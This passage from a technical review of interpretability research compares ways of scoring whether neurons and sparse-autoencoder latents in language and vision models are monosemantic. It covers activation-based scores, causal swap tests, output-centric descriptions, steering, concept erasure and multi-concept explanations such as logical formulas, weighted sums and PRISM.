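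### Whether DAME counts concepts

The objection that Zhang and Wang raise against other scores also applies to DAME, which could score a latent that responds to unrelated concepts above a monosemantic one. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on recipes, 5 on tax law and 1 on football. Given the explanation "recipes most, then tax law, then football", the judge could rank one passage of each kind perfectly, so the latent would score 100%. A monosemantic latent might instead fire on all Arabic script with exactly the same activation. The judge can't tell from the text which of two Arabic passages belongs in the high group, so this latent would score 50% at most. The judge would get the full order right half the time if the low group contains only passages without Arabic, and one time in six if all three passages contain Arabic.

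Zhang and Wang concede much of this in an appendix, where they write that predicting a latent's behaviour doesn't establish how many concepts the latent represents, and that DAME provides evidence relevant to monosemanticity but doesn't prove it.

Their main protection against lists is the 15-word limit, which they hope will push the explainer towards a single concept. But "fires on cats, cars, tax law, Korean text and HTTP requests" names five unrelated concepts in 11 words. The explainer also exceeded the limit, with sentences averaging about 23 words. Zhang and Wang raised the limit to 60 words on 28 autoencoders. Explanations grew to about 35 words and overall accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2%, but the gap between dominant latents and the rest hardly changed (4.5 points before and 4.8 after). If dominant latents had scored badly because they responded to more concepts than a short sentence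 could list, the extra words should have helped them most.

Part of the reason may be that the explainer is given only the 20 strongest passages. If a second concept activates the latent less strongly, those passages may not include it, and then a longer explanation would not help. DAME would give the latent a lower score, which is right for a mixed latent, but the cause would be an incomplete explanation. A better choice of passages would raise the score without changing the latent.

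Zhang and Wang have stronger evidence from artificial data, where they know the concepts and need neither an explainer nor a judge. For each latent in 210 small autoencoders, they found the concept that was most consistently present when the latent fired. If that concept is present on a share $r$ of the latent's firings and a share $p$ of all inputs, the score is

$$\frac{r - p}{1 - p}.$$

This is specificity corrected for common concepts. It is 1 for a latent that never fires without the concept and 0 for one that fires regardless of it. The average was 0.08 to 0.09 for the most dominant quarter and 0.10 to 0.11 for the rest, depending on the autoencoder's size. This supports the claim about dominant latents with a test that an explanation can't pass by listing concepts. But the difference is again small, and both averages are so close to 0 that hardly any of these latents can have been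 monosemantic.

They also compared each latent with pairs of concepts in 105 of the same autoencoders. The activations of dominant latents had an average correlation of 0.45 with their best single concept and 0.62 with the presence of either of two concepts, so many of these latents behave more like the cat-and-car neuron than like a detector of one thing. For the other latents, the correlations were lower, at 0.27 and 0.36.

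Another way to count concepts is to count explanations. The workflow in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* flags a latent as polysemantic if two explanations with clearly different meanings both score well and neither is better overall, meaning at least as good on all seven measures and strictly better on at least one. This rule addresses the objection more directly than DAME does, because a mixed latent should support several separate explanations. But if a latent fires on both cats and cars, the explanations "cats" and "cars" each account for only some of its firings, and either may score too low to count. A combined explanation, "cats or cars", would score higher than both, and an agent that looks for the best explanation is likely to find it.

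### One unit on every score

A made-up example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 100 show cats, 100 show cars and 800 show neither. One unit has an activation of 1 on every cat image, 0.5 on every car image and 0 on the rest. A pure unit, for comparison, has an activation of 1 on every cat image and 0 on the rest.

| Score | Pure cat unit | Cat-and-car unit |
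|---|---|---|
| Specificity for "cat" | 100% | 50% |
| Jermyn and colleagues' ratio | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Activation-weighted similarity | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Jensen-Shannon separability of cats and cars | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score for "cat" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correlation with its best explanation | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Filus and Pokuciński name the similarity, separability and Feature Monosemanticity scores in the table as existing measures of monosemanticity. The mixed unit gets the maximum score on two of the three.

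**Specificity.** The unit fires on 200 images, and 100 of them show cats, so its specificity is 100/200, or 50%.

**The ratio for toy models.** This is the strongest response to a single concept divided by the sum of the responses to all concepts:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5} = 0.67.$$

**Similarity.** Suppose two images of the same concept have a similarity of 0.8, and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.2. Each pair of images gets a weight equal to the product of their activations. Pairs that include an image of neither concept have a weight of 0, which leaves three kinds of pair:

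| Pair | Number of pairs | Weight of each | Total weight | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 4,950 | 1 | 4,950 | 0.8 |
| A cat and a car | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Two cars | 4,950 | 0.25 | 1,237.5 | 0.8 |

The score is the weighted average:

$$\frac{0.8 \times (4{,}950 + 1{,}237.5) + 0.2 \times 5{,}000}{11{,}187.5} = \frac{5{,}950}{11{,}187.5} = 0.53.$$

For the pure unit, only pairs of cats have any weight, so its score is 0.8.

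**Separability.** Pick a cat or a car with equal probability. Before you see the activation, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about which it is. Activations of 1 always mean a cat and activations of 0.5 always mean a car, so the activation removes all of that uncertainty:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0}{\log_2 2}} = 1.$$

If the unit's activation on cars were also 1, the two distributions would be identical and the score would drop to 0, even though the unit would still respond to the same two concepts.

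**The Feature Monosemanticity Score.** A decision tree can recognise every cat by checking whether the activation is above 0.75, so the unit's accuracy for "cat" is 1. If no other unit carries any information about cats, accuracy without this unit falls to 0.5, the level of guessing. Local disentanglement is then $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. Adding other units to the tree can't improve a perfect result, so global disentanglement is also 1, and the score is

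$$1 \times \frac{1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

If the tree can use two thresholds on the same unit, it can also recognise every car by selecting activations between 0.25 and 0.75. The unit would then also score perfectly for "car", provided no other unit carries information about cars.

**Explanations.** For the simulation score, let a judge predict 1 for every image that fits the explanation and 0 for the rest. With the third explanation below, it predicts 0.5 for cars. The unit's average activation is

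$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.5}{1{,}000} = 0.15,$$

and the variance of its activations is

$$\frac{100 \times 1^2 + 100 \times 0.5^2}{1{,}000} - 0.15^2 = 0.1025.$$

The explanation "cats" leads to an average prediction of 0.1, with a variance of $0.1 - 0.1^2 = 0.09$. The average product of prediction and activation is 0.1, because only the cats contribute to it. The covariance is therefore $0.1 - 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.085$, and the correlation is

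$$\frac{0.085}{\sqrt{0.1025 \times 0.09}} = 0.88.$$

The same steps give the correlations for two fuller explanations. The last column shows how often a judge would correctly rank an image of a cat, one of a car and one of neither, as in DAME, if it guessed whenever the explanation didn't determine the order.

| Explanation | Variance of predictions | Covariance | Correlation | Correct rankings |
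|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats" | 0.09 | 0.085 | 0.88 | 50% |
| "Cats or cars" | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 50% |
| "Cats, and cars half as strongly" | 0.1025 | 0.1025 | 1.0 | 100% |

The explanation "cats" scores 0.88, above the 0.8 threshold OpenAI used to select its best explanations, although it misses half of the images on which the unit fires. Naming the second concept raises the score to 0.94, and adding its strength raises it to 1.0, the same score that "cats" gets for a unit that fires only on cats.

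## Whether the unit plays one causal role in the network

All of these scores depend on the unit's activations, and none would change if the unit had no effect on the rest of the network. But one of the five readings of "monosemantic" requires the unit to play a single causal role. Different weights determine what makes a unit fire and what its firing changes, so either can be simple when the other is not.

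A latent that fires only on mentions of France has one trigger but may have several effects. It might make "Paris" more likely after "The capital is" and "French" more likely after "The people there speak", because later layers combine what it adds with the rest of the text. A unit whose triggers have little in common could also have a single effect. For example, it might fire on "Eiffel", "water" and "control" and always make "tower" more likely as the next word. A researcher who read only its top passages would see the varied triggers and call it polysemantic.

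### Swapping a unit's value

On the causal reading, a unit is monosemantic if it corresponds to one variable in a model of the computation, meaning an account of the steps that the network follows. For the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the steps might be to store the year, add 1 and output the result. To find out whether a particular unit is the stored year, researchers can swap its value between two inputs:

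1. Run the network on "The year after 2001 is" and record the unit's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but set the unit to the recorded activation.
3. Compare the output with the prediction. If the unit is the stored year, the network should answer 2002 instead of 2024.

Consider two made-up networks, each with two units whose activations are both the year minus 2000. Network A outputs 2001 plus the activation of unit 1. Network B outputs 2001 plus the average of the two activations. Both networks always answer correctly, but the swaps give different results:

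| Unit swapped | Output of network A | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2024 | 2024 |
| Unit 1 | 2002 | 2013 |
| Unit 2 | 2024 | 2013 |
| Both | 2002 | 2002 |

All four units track the year perfectly, so no score based on activations could distinguish them. Only unit 1 in network A stores the year on its own. Unit 2 in network A has no effect, and network B spreads the year over two units.

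Huang's test of preposition neurons used the opposite kind of swap, replacing one preposition with another and predicting that nothing would change. A neuron with no effect on the output would also pass that test, so a convincing case needs both kinds of swap. Huang suggests that the results for loss were inconsistent because other parts of the network also add to words' scores. A neuron that raises the scores of certain words may therefore have no consistent effect on which word scores highest.

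Tests on artificial data also need interventions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that even a perfect match between a latent's direction and a true feature is only a correlation. Its causal check compares the effect of removing the latent on the matching feature with the effect on the other features. A ratio near 1 means that the removal does general damage. Interventions can also give false results. An early version of the paper's code pushed a latent in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly 0, although the latent did have an effect.

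### Observation and intervention compared

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL by observation and intervention. For the observational test, they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the phrases on which it fired fitted the explanation. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday.

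They also showed how a false explanation can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, five random passages have only about a 0.5% chance of including it and exposing the mistake.

For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues needed tasks that the model always solves and whose answers depend on the concept. One prompt was "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also", which the model should continue with "played". Other tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers and naming capitals. The researchers chose groups of neurons at random, by GPT-4's explanations, or by how closely the neurons' activations matched the relevant words, and then swapped those neurons' activations.

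On most tasks, the groups of neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random groups. They did better than random for numbers, but far worse than the groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

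This is strong evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against them as descriptions of what makes the neurons fire. In network B, "tracks the year" is true of both units, although swapping either one alone gives the wrong answer. The same description can also fit neurons with different functions. Huang and colleagues note that "numerical values" could describe both an early neuron that detects a number and a later one that helps compare two numbers.

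### Descriptions built from outputs

If a unit's trigger and effect differ, a description based on the passages that activate it most may miss the effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that fires on text about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, the trigger and effect suggest that the unit promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

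They built descriptions of a unit from its outputs in two ways. The first uses only the weights to work out which tokens the unit's direction promotes or suppresses. The second sets the unit to a high activation on 32 random prompts and finds the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers raised the unit's activation while the unit's model wrote text, and did the same with two random units. A judge then picked the set of texts that best matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

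Descriptions based on top passages generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 latents, the judge chose correctly for 49% of the passage-based descriptions and for 55% to 57% of the output-based ones. Combining the two sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents:

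| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output description is broader | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

For most of these latents, the trigger and the effect are related, so a second description doesn't usually indicate an unrelated concept. But the sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, and latents with a less obvious role may be more common outside it.

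Output descriptions can help researchers find inputs that activate a latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for latents with no known activating input. The prompts activated 62% of these latents in the model's running state, but only 9% in its multi-layer perceptrons. They tried about 1,600 prompts per latent, so even the 62% rate doesn't show the descriptions were precise.

### Latents that detect and latents that steer

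Researchers can steer a model by raising a latent's activation to make a concept appear in the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the latents that detect a concept are rarely the ones that steer towards it. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The latent's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when they raise the latent's activation.

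In a sample of 6,800 latents from two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Latents in the layers between tended to score low on both.

One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost 0. When the researchers raised its activation a lot, the model wrote "school" over and over. We would expect this if the latent's role is to record that the current word is "primary", though Arad and colleagues treat it as a failure to steer. The output score doesn't capture this role because it measures the effect on "primary" itself rather than on the words that follow it. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising its activation makes the model write about hair.

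This helps explain some disappointing steering results. *Position* describes a comparison in which researchers steered with the latent that best predicted each concept, and both prompting and fine-tuning worked better. In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* likewise reported that correlation with a behaviour is not the best criterion for choosing which latents to steer with.

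Arad and colleagues report that after they removed latents with low output scores, the steering score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The two- to threefold improvement they report compares their filtered results with those of an earlier study, in which prompting scored about 1.07. The filtered average leaves out the concepts whose latents failed the filter. The output score is therefore useful for choosing among latents, but a given concept may have no good latent.

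### What the weights show

A latent can also have an effect that is not tied to any particular word. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for a latent's role in its weights, without running the model on any text. They compare the encoder's weights with the model's input-token vectors to predict which tokens switch the latent on, and the decoder direction with the output-token vectors to predict which tokens the latent promotes.

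They also check whether the latent affects the next attention layer. In an attention module, each token has a query, which determines what kinds of tokens it attends to, and a key, which determines how much attention it receives from later tokens. A latent that changes a token's query or key can redirect attention even if neither its trigger nor its output is a recognisable token. The passages that activate it most strongly might have nothing obvious in common.

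Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, although this share depends on thresholds they chose partly by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents in early layers tended to recognise input tokens, while those in late layers tended to promote output tokens. Arad and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2.

Liu and Deng tested these predictions by setting latents to zero. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing a latent predicted to promote a token changed that token's score more than removing a comparable latent did. The median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of comparable latents for latents predicted to act through queries, and 9 to 37 times for those predicted to act through keys.

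The weights are therefore a good guide to some of a latent's effects. But these tests used only the prompt that activated each latent most, so they don't show whether the latent does the same thing on other prompts. A latent that promotes certain tokens may also direct attention, so the roles can overlap.

### The same latent in different contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how consistent a latent's effects are. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Let $v_i$ be the direction of that change in context $i$, scaled to length 1. The average similarity between the effects in $n$ contexts is

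$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

It is 1 if removing the latent always changes the scores in the same direction, and about 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Across three autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Hoang and colleagues analysed 10,632 latents connected with the countries that cities are in, and found a consistent direction for only 25. Depending on the autoencoder, 14% to 36% of the latents had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. They also studied 239 latents active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and found a consistent direction for only three.

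Removing nine of those 239 latents together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine comparable latents left it at about 94% on average.

A latent whose effects have no consistent direction can still have a single role. Suppose a latent switches copying on. Removing it makes "apple" less likely when the word to copy is "apple", and "car" less likely when the word is "car". These effects point in different directions, so $C$ is close to 0, but whether to copy is a single variable that explains both. Swapping the latent's value between a prompt that requires copying and one that doesn't would be a better test of that role. Hoang and colleagues similarly argue that a shared function need not produce a shared direction. Their results are a serious problem for steering with one fixed direction, but a smaller one for the causal reading of monosemanticity.

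### Erasing one concept

If each latent served only one concept, researchers could erase a concept by setting its latents to zero, without affecting other concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues call this approach full masking. They compared it with partial suppression, testing each method on autoencoder latents and on the original models' neurons.

Partial suppression weakens an activation according to how strongly it indicates the target concept. In their own version, an activation $x$ becomes

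$$\big(1 - p(c \mid x)\big)\,x,$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an activation of $x$ came from concept $c$, assuming that all the concepts are equally common. The method leaves $x$ unchanged if it is far from the usual range for the concept. Suppose a latent's activation is usually close to 5 on sports news and close to 2 on business news. To erase sports, this method would reduce activations near 5 almost to zero and barely change those near 2. Full masking would remove both.

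One study measured success by how much more the model's accuracy, or its confidence, fell on the target concept than on other concepts. The study's own partial method worked better on latents than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, and an existing partial method did so in all 40. Full masking worked better on latents in only 19 of 40.

Full masking tests more directly whether latents have single roles, and on that test latents did no better than neurons overall. Their advantage appeared when the method could use the level of activation, which the separability score also depends on. This is most likely because many of the masked latents still served several of the labelled concepts, at different strengths. The selection method may have contributed, because choosing latents with high activations on one concept can include latents that are active on all of them. The comparisons also reused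 the same models and datasets, so 38 successes out of 40 are weaker evidence than they would be if the comparisons were independent.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found similar side effects from strengthening concepts instead of erasing them. In Pythia-70M, steering with a concept's latents made that concept more prominent but also significantly affected concepts that should have stayed the same.

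### Whether selective units matter more

A unit can have one role without being important. In 2018, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested whether image networks depend most on the units most selective for one class. The researchers set units to zero one at a time and measured the increase in loss. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less.

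Removing one unit at a time can be misleading if other units play the same role. Suppose two units both detect dogs, and later layers respond if either fires. The network still recognises dogs after one is removed, but not after both are. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that relying on single-unit removal could explain why later studies disagreed. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the 2018 result for single units, but found that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they removed several units together. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

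More recent results are also mixed. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), removing neurons that respond selectively to the person or thing performing an action reduced performance by 2.9% and 1.9% in two small models but improved it by 1.9% and 14.4% in two larger ones. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the broader question of whether monosemanticity helps or harms a model's performance is unsettled.

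Overall loss is a poor test of a specialised role, because a neuron that distinguishes the senses of "bank" may be essential for that word and make almost no difference to average performance.

### One variable with several uses

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* counts a unit as monosemantic only if it corresponds to a single causally relevant variable. This requirement usefully excludes variables that a researcher can detect but the network does not use. It also excludes unit 2 in network A, which most researchers would call monosemantic if they looked only at its activations. It is correct to say that this unit's activation rises with the year, but not that the unit stores the year that the network uses to answer. Researchers would avoid confusion by saying whether they mean that a unit has a single trigger or a single causal role.

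If a feature's meaning is its use in the network, as Smith holds, then a latent that different circuits use in different ways may not correspond to one variable. But one variable can have several uses. In a program that controls a heating system, one part may display the temperature while another uses it to decide when to turn on the boiler, and both read the same variable. The France latent can likewise carry the same information whether it promotes "Paris" or "French". The single-variable claim fails only if the information the unit carries differs between contexts.

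Smith's noun-number latents may carry noun number everywhere but be most active in one kind of text, or they may carry it in relative clauses and something else in other contexts.

Swapping a latent's value between sentences could help to show whether it plays one causal role throughout the network or only within one circuit. "The key that the man lost" takes "is", while "The keys that the man lost" takes "are". If a latent carries noun number, swapping its value between the two sentences should push the model towards the other verb. Researchers could then try similar swaps in the kinds of passages that activate the latent most. If noun number predicts the results in both settings, one variable is enough to describe the latent's role. If it predicts only the results in the first setting, the latent is monosemantic within the relative-clause circuit but not across the whole network.

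## Explanations that name several concepts

Sparse autoencoders replace a polysemantic neuron with other units. Researchers can instead keep the neuron and write an explanation that covers everything it responds to. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes both approaches as responses to polysemanticity.

Explanations with several concepts can take different forms. Take again the made-up unit with an activation of 1 on every image of a cat and 0.5 on every image of a car:

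| Form | Explanation of the unit |
|---|---|
| Logical formula | Cat OR car |
| A formula for each activation range | High: cat. Medium: car |
| Weighted sum | 1 × cat + 0.5 × car |
| An explanation for each incoming circuit | Cat when neurons for fur and whiskers drive it, car when neurons for wheels and windows do |
| Several labels | "Cats"; "cars" |

Researchers developed most of these forms for image networks before 2025, and recent work on language models mainly uses the last one.

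### Logical formulas

An early method called Network Dissection gave each neuron the single label that fitted it best. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let the explanation be a formula that joins several labels with AND, OR and NOT. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that recognises scenes. Each unit has an activation at every position in an image, and the images came with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,105 concepts. If $N$ is the set of pixels where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, and $L$ is the set of pixels that fit the formula, the fit is the intersection over union:

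$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N \cup L|}.$$

The search begins with the single concepts that fit best. At each step it extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results.

For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best three-concept formula was "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", with an IoU of 0.12. A ten-concept formula added five more kinds of sports ground and excluded football fields and railings, which raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, and "bullring" alone described it poorly.

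Across all units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. The fit was still loose, because if a unit and its formula cover equally large areas, an IoU of 0.099 means that only 18% of each area lies inside the other, compared with 11% for 0.059.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic. Among the other 88, they found 28 whose formulas looked like lists of unrelated things but whose images had something in common. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and its images all contained vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. A formula with several concepts may therefore be a roundabout description of one concept missing from the vocabulary, so it doesn't prove that the unit is polysemantic.

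The method also works on text. In a network that predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, a unit fired mainly when the second sentence mentioned eating, sitting or sleeping, and its firing made the answer "contradiction" more likely. The verbs describe different activities, but the network seems to use them as a single shortcut.

Because the search keeps only a few formulas at each step, it can miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula among those built up one concept at a time. Depending on the network, between 9% and 39% of the formulas from the older kind of search were not the best available. But the gains were small, with average IoU for the affected units in ResNet-18 rising from 0.073 to 0.077.

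One of their examples reveals a more basic problem. The older search described a unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while theirs gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas have the same IoU because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. They make opposite predictions about such an image, so at least one would be wrong, and no score on this dataset can show which.

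### A formula for each range of activation

Mu and Andreas explained only a unit's strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's activations above zero into five ranges and searched for a three-concept formula for each. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as its activation rose.

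They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, though they caution that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas found 31% when they looked only at the strongest activations. The comparison still supports the earlier point that a unit can look monosemantic to someone who reads only its strongest activations.

The average IoU was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for a single formula of the same length. But the average was 0.27 for the lowest of the five ranges and only 0.09 for the highest. The formulas for the lowest range were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the search returned the same kind of formula for untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues concluded that activations in this range usually don't track any specific concept.

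A high IoU is easy to get by accident when both areas are large. Suppose a list of colours covers half of all pixels and a range of activation covers a third, and the two are unrelated. They overlap on a sixth of the pixels, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1/6}{1/2 + 1/3 - 1/6} = 0.25.$$

This is close to the actual average of 0.27 for the lowest range. Most of the improvement in the overall average is therefore weak evidence of the explanations' quality. The gain is mainly in the middle ranges, where the formulas describe behaviour that earlier explanations left out.

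Some evidence suggests that activation ranges are informative in language models too. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) cite work by Haider and colleagues in which the concepts a neuron responds to occupy activation ranges with little overlap.

### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, first measured how much a neuron's strongest activations matter by removing neurons from ResNet-50 one at a time and recording the effect on its accuracy and loss for 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. An explanation of those images alone would therefore leave out nearly all of the neuron's effect.

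They explain a neuron as a weighted sum that predicts its activation on any image $x$:

$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + \dots + w_n P(c_n \mid x).$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present, which comes from labels or from a model that compares images with words. The method adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when no further concept would raise the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02 on images not used to fit the weights.

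One neuron in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs. Methods based on its top-activating images had missed the dogs, but the weighted sum includes them.

The explanations for this layer contained 4.7 concepts on average, and their average correlation with the real activations on new images was 0.38. The best earlier method, which gives each neuron one label, reached 0.19. Part of the advantage came from using closely related models to write and test the explanations. With a different model for testing, the correlations fell to 0.30 and 0.17.

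They also adapted OpenAI's stricter test, which replaces the real activations with the predicted ones. A perfect explanation would score 1, and predicting the neuron's average every time would score 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the best earlier method 0.02. Explanations that named several concepts did clearly better than those that named one, but neither kind came close to reproducing what the neuron contributes.

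The number of concepts in an explanation is not a reliable measure of a neuron's polysemanticity. Explanations for neurons in two vision transformers averaged fewer than two concepts. Oikarinen and Weng think this is because many of the neurons were either fairly monosemantic or very hard to interpret. When a neuron is very hard to interpret, the search stops early because no concept improves the explanation.

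They prefer sums to range-by-range formulas, which need 15 concepts per neuron and are hard to understand. A sum can also express that a neuron responds half as strongly to cars as to cats, which a single formula can't. But formulas are better for combinations. The formula "red AND high" exactly describes the neuron described earlier that fires only when a red light and a high tone occur together. If the four cases are equally common, the best weighted sum of "red" and "high" has a correlation of only 0.82 with that neuron's activation, because it wrongly predicts some activation when just one is present.

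### One explanation for each incoming circuit

A neuron may respond to cats because of one group of earlier neurons and to cars because of another. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this to split a neuron into several "virtual" neurons without changing the network. They take the 100 images that activate the neuron most and calculate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to its activation on each image. If $a_k$ is the activation of the neuron they want to explain and $a_i$ is that of a neuron in the layer below, the contribution is

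$$R_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i},$$

the lower neuron's activation times the sensitivity of the upper neuron to it. They then sort the images into groups with similar contributions. Each group is a virtual neuron, and its images serve as the explanation. For one neuron, the groups were shaggy dogs and mazes.

This form is particularly useful for attribution. Given a new image, a researcher can calculate the contributions and see which group they most resemble. So even if a dog and a maze produce the same activation, the researcher can tell which meaning applies.

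To test the method, Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the images in each group were. Their groups were more distinct than those from an earlier method, which sorts images by the activations of the whole layer. They did not ask people to judge the groups. The CLIP measure was also imperfect, since it separated dogs from toy windmills for a neuron that seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears.

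Another weakness is that the researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance. With two groups, the method divides even a perfectly monosemantic neuron, and it separated one neuron poorly because that neuron seemed to have three meanings. As measured by CLIP, splitting in two made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50.

### Several labels for a vision neuron

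Describe-and-Dissect (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*) normally gives each neuron one label. It captions the images that activate the neuron most and uses a language model to summarise what they share in five candidate labels. It then generates ten images for each candidate and uses the neuron's responses to them to choose the best label.

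To explain polysemantic neurons, Bai and colleagues keep several of the best candidate labels and drop any that are too similar to a better one. One neuron's explanation included polka dots, metal textures and black-and-white patterns. Several labels are more informative than one, but they may describe different aspects of the same images instead of different kinds of image. The candidates also start as summaries of what most of the captions share, so a rare second concept may never become a candidate.

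The results are examples, with no score for the sets of labels. The similarity threshold is also questionable. The method drops a label if its CLIP similarity to a better one is above 0.81, but in another of their experiments, labeling every neuron "depiction" gave an average similarity of 0.79 to people's descriptions. Short texts with little in common can therefore come close to the threshold.

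### PRISM

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* brought this approach to language models and added a way to measure how different the labels are. PRISM explains a unit in three steps:

1. It runs a large collection of web text through the model and takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's average activations, spread evenly over that range.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the passages into five groups by the similarity of their embeddings.
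3. For each group, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 passages with the highest activations, with the most active words in brackets, and writes a short label.

A single dominant concept can supply all of the 20 strongest passages. Sampling evenly from the top 1% makes this less likely, but it still leaves out the other 99%, including any concept that activates the unit only weakly.

PRISM's polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the labels. If $s_1, \dots, s_5$ are the embeddings of the five labels, scaled to length 1, there are ten pairs and the score is

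$$\frac{1}{10} \sum_{i<j} s_i \cdot s_j.$$

Despite its name, a high score suggests that the unit is monosemantic. A low score suggests that it is polysemantic.

PRISM checks whether a label is accurate by adapting a test that *CoSy* (2024) introduced for image networks. Gemini writes ten texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on 1,000 unrelated texts. The result is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the ten activates the unit more than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect label scores 1, and a useless one should score about 0.5.

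The paper tested about 60 units from each of four sources. For single-label explanations, it used OpenAI's method on GPT-2 XL and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method on the rest. Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2.

| Units | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average label | Single-label method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
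| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PRISM's best label did much better than the single label on GPT-2 XL and somewhat better on Llama. It did no better on the latents of GPT-2 small and slightly worse on those of Gemma Scope, although the uncertainty there is too large to tell which method is better.

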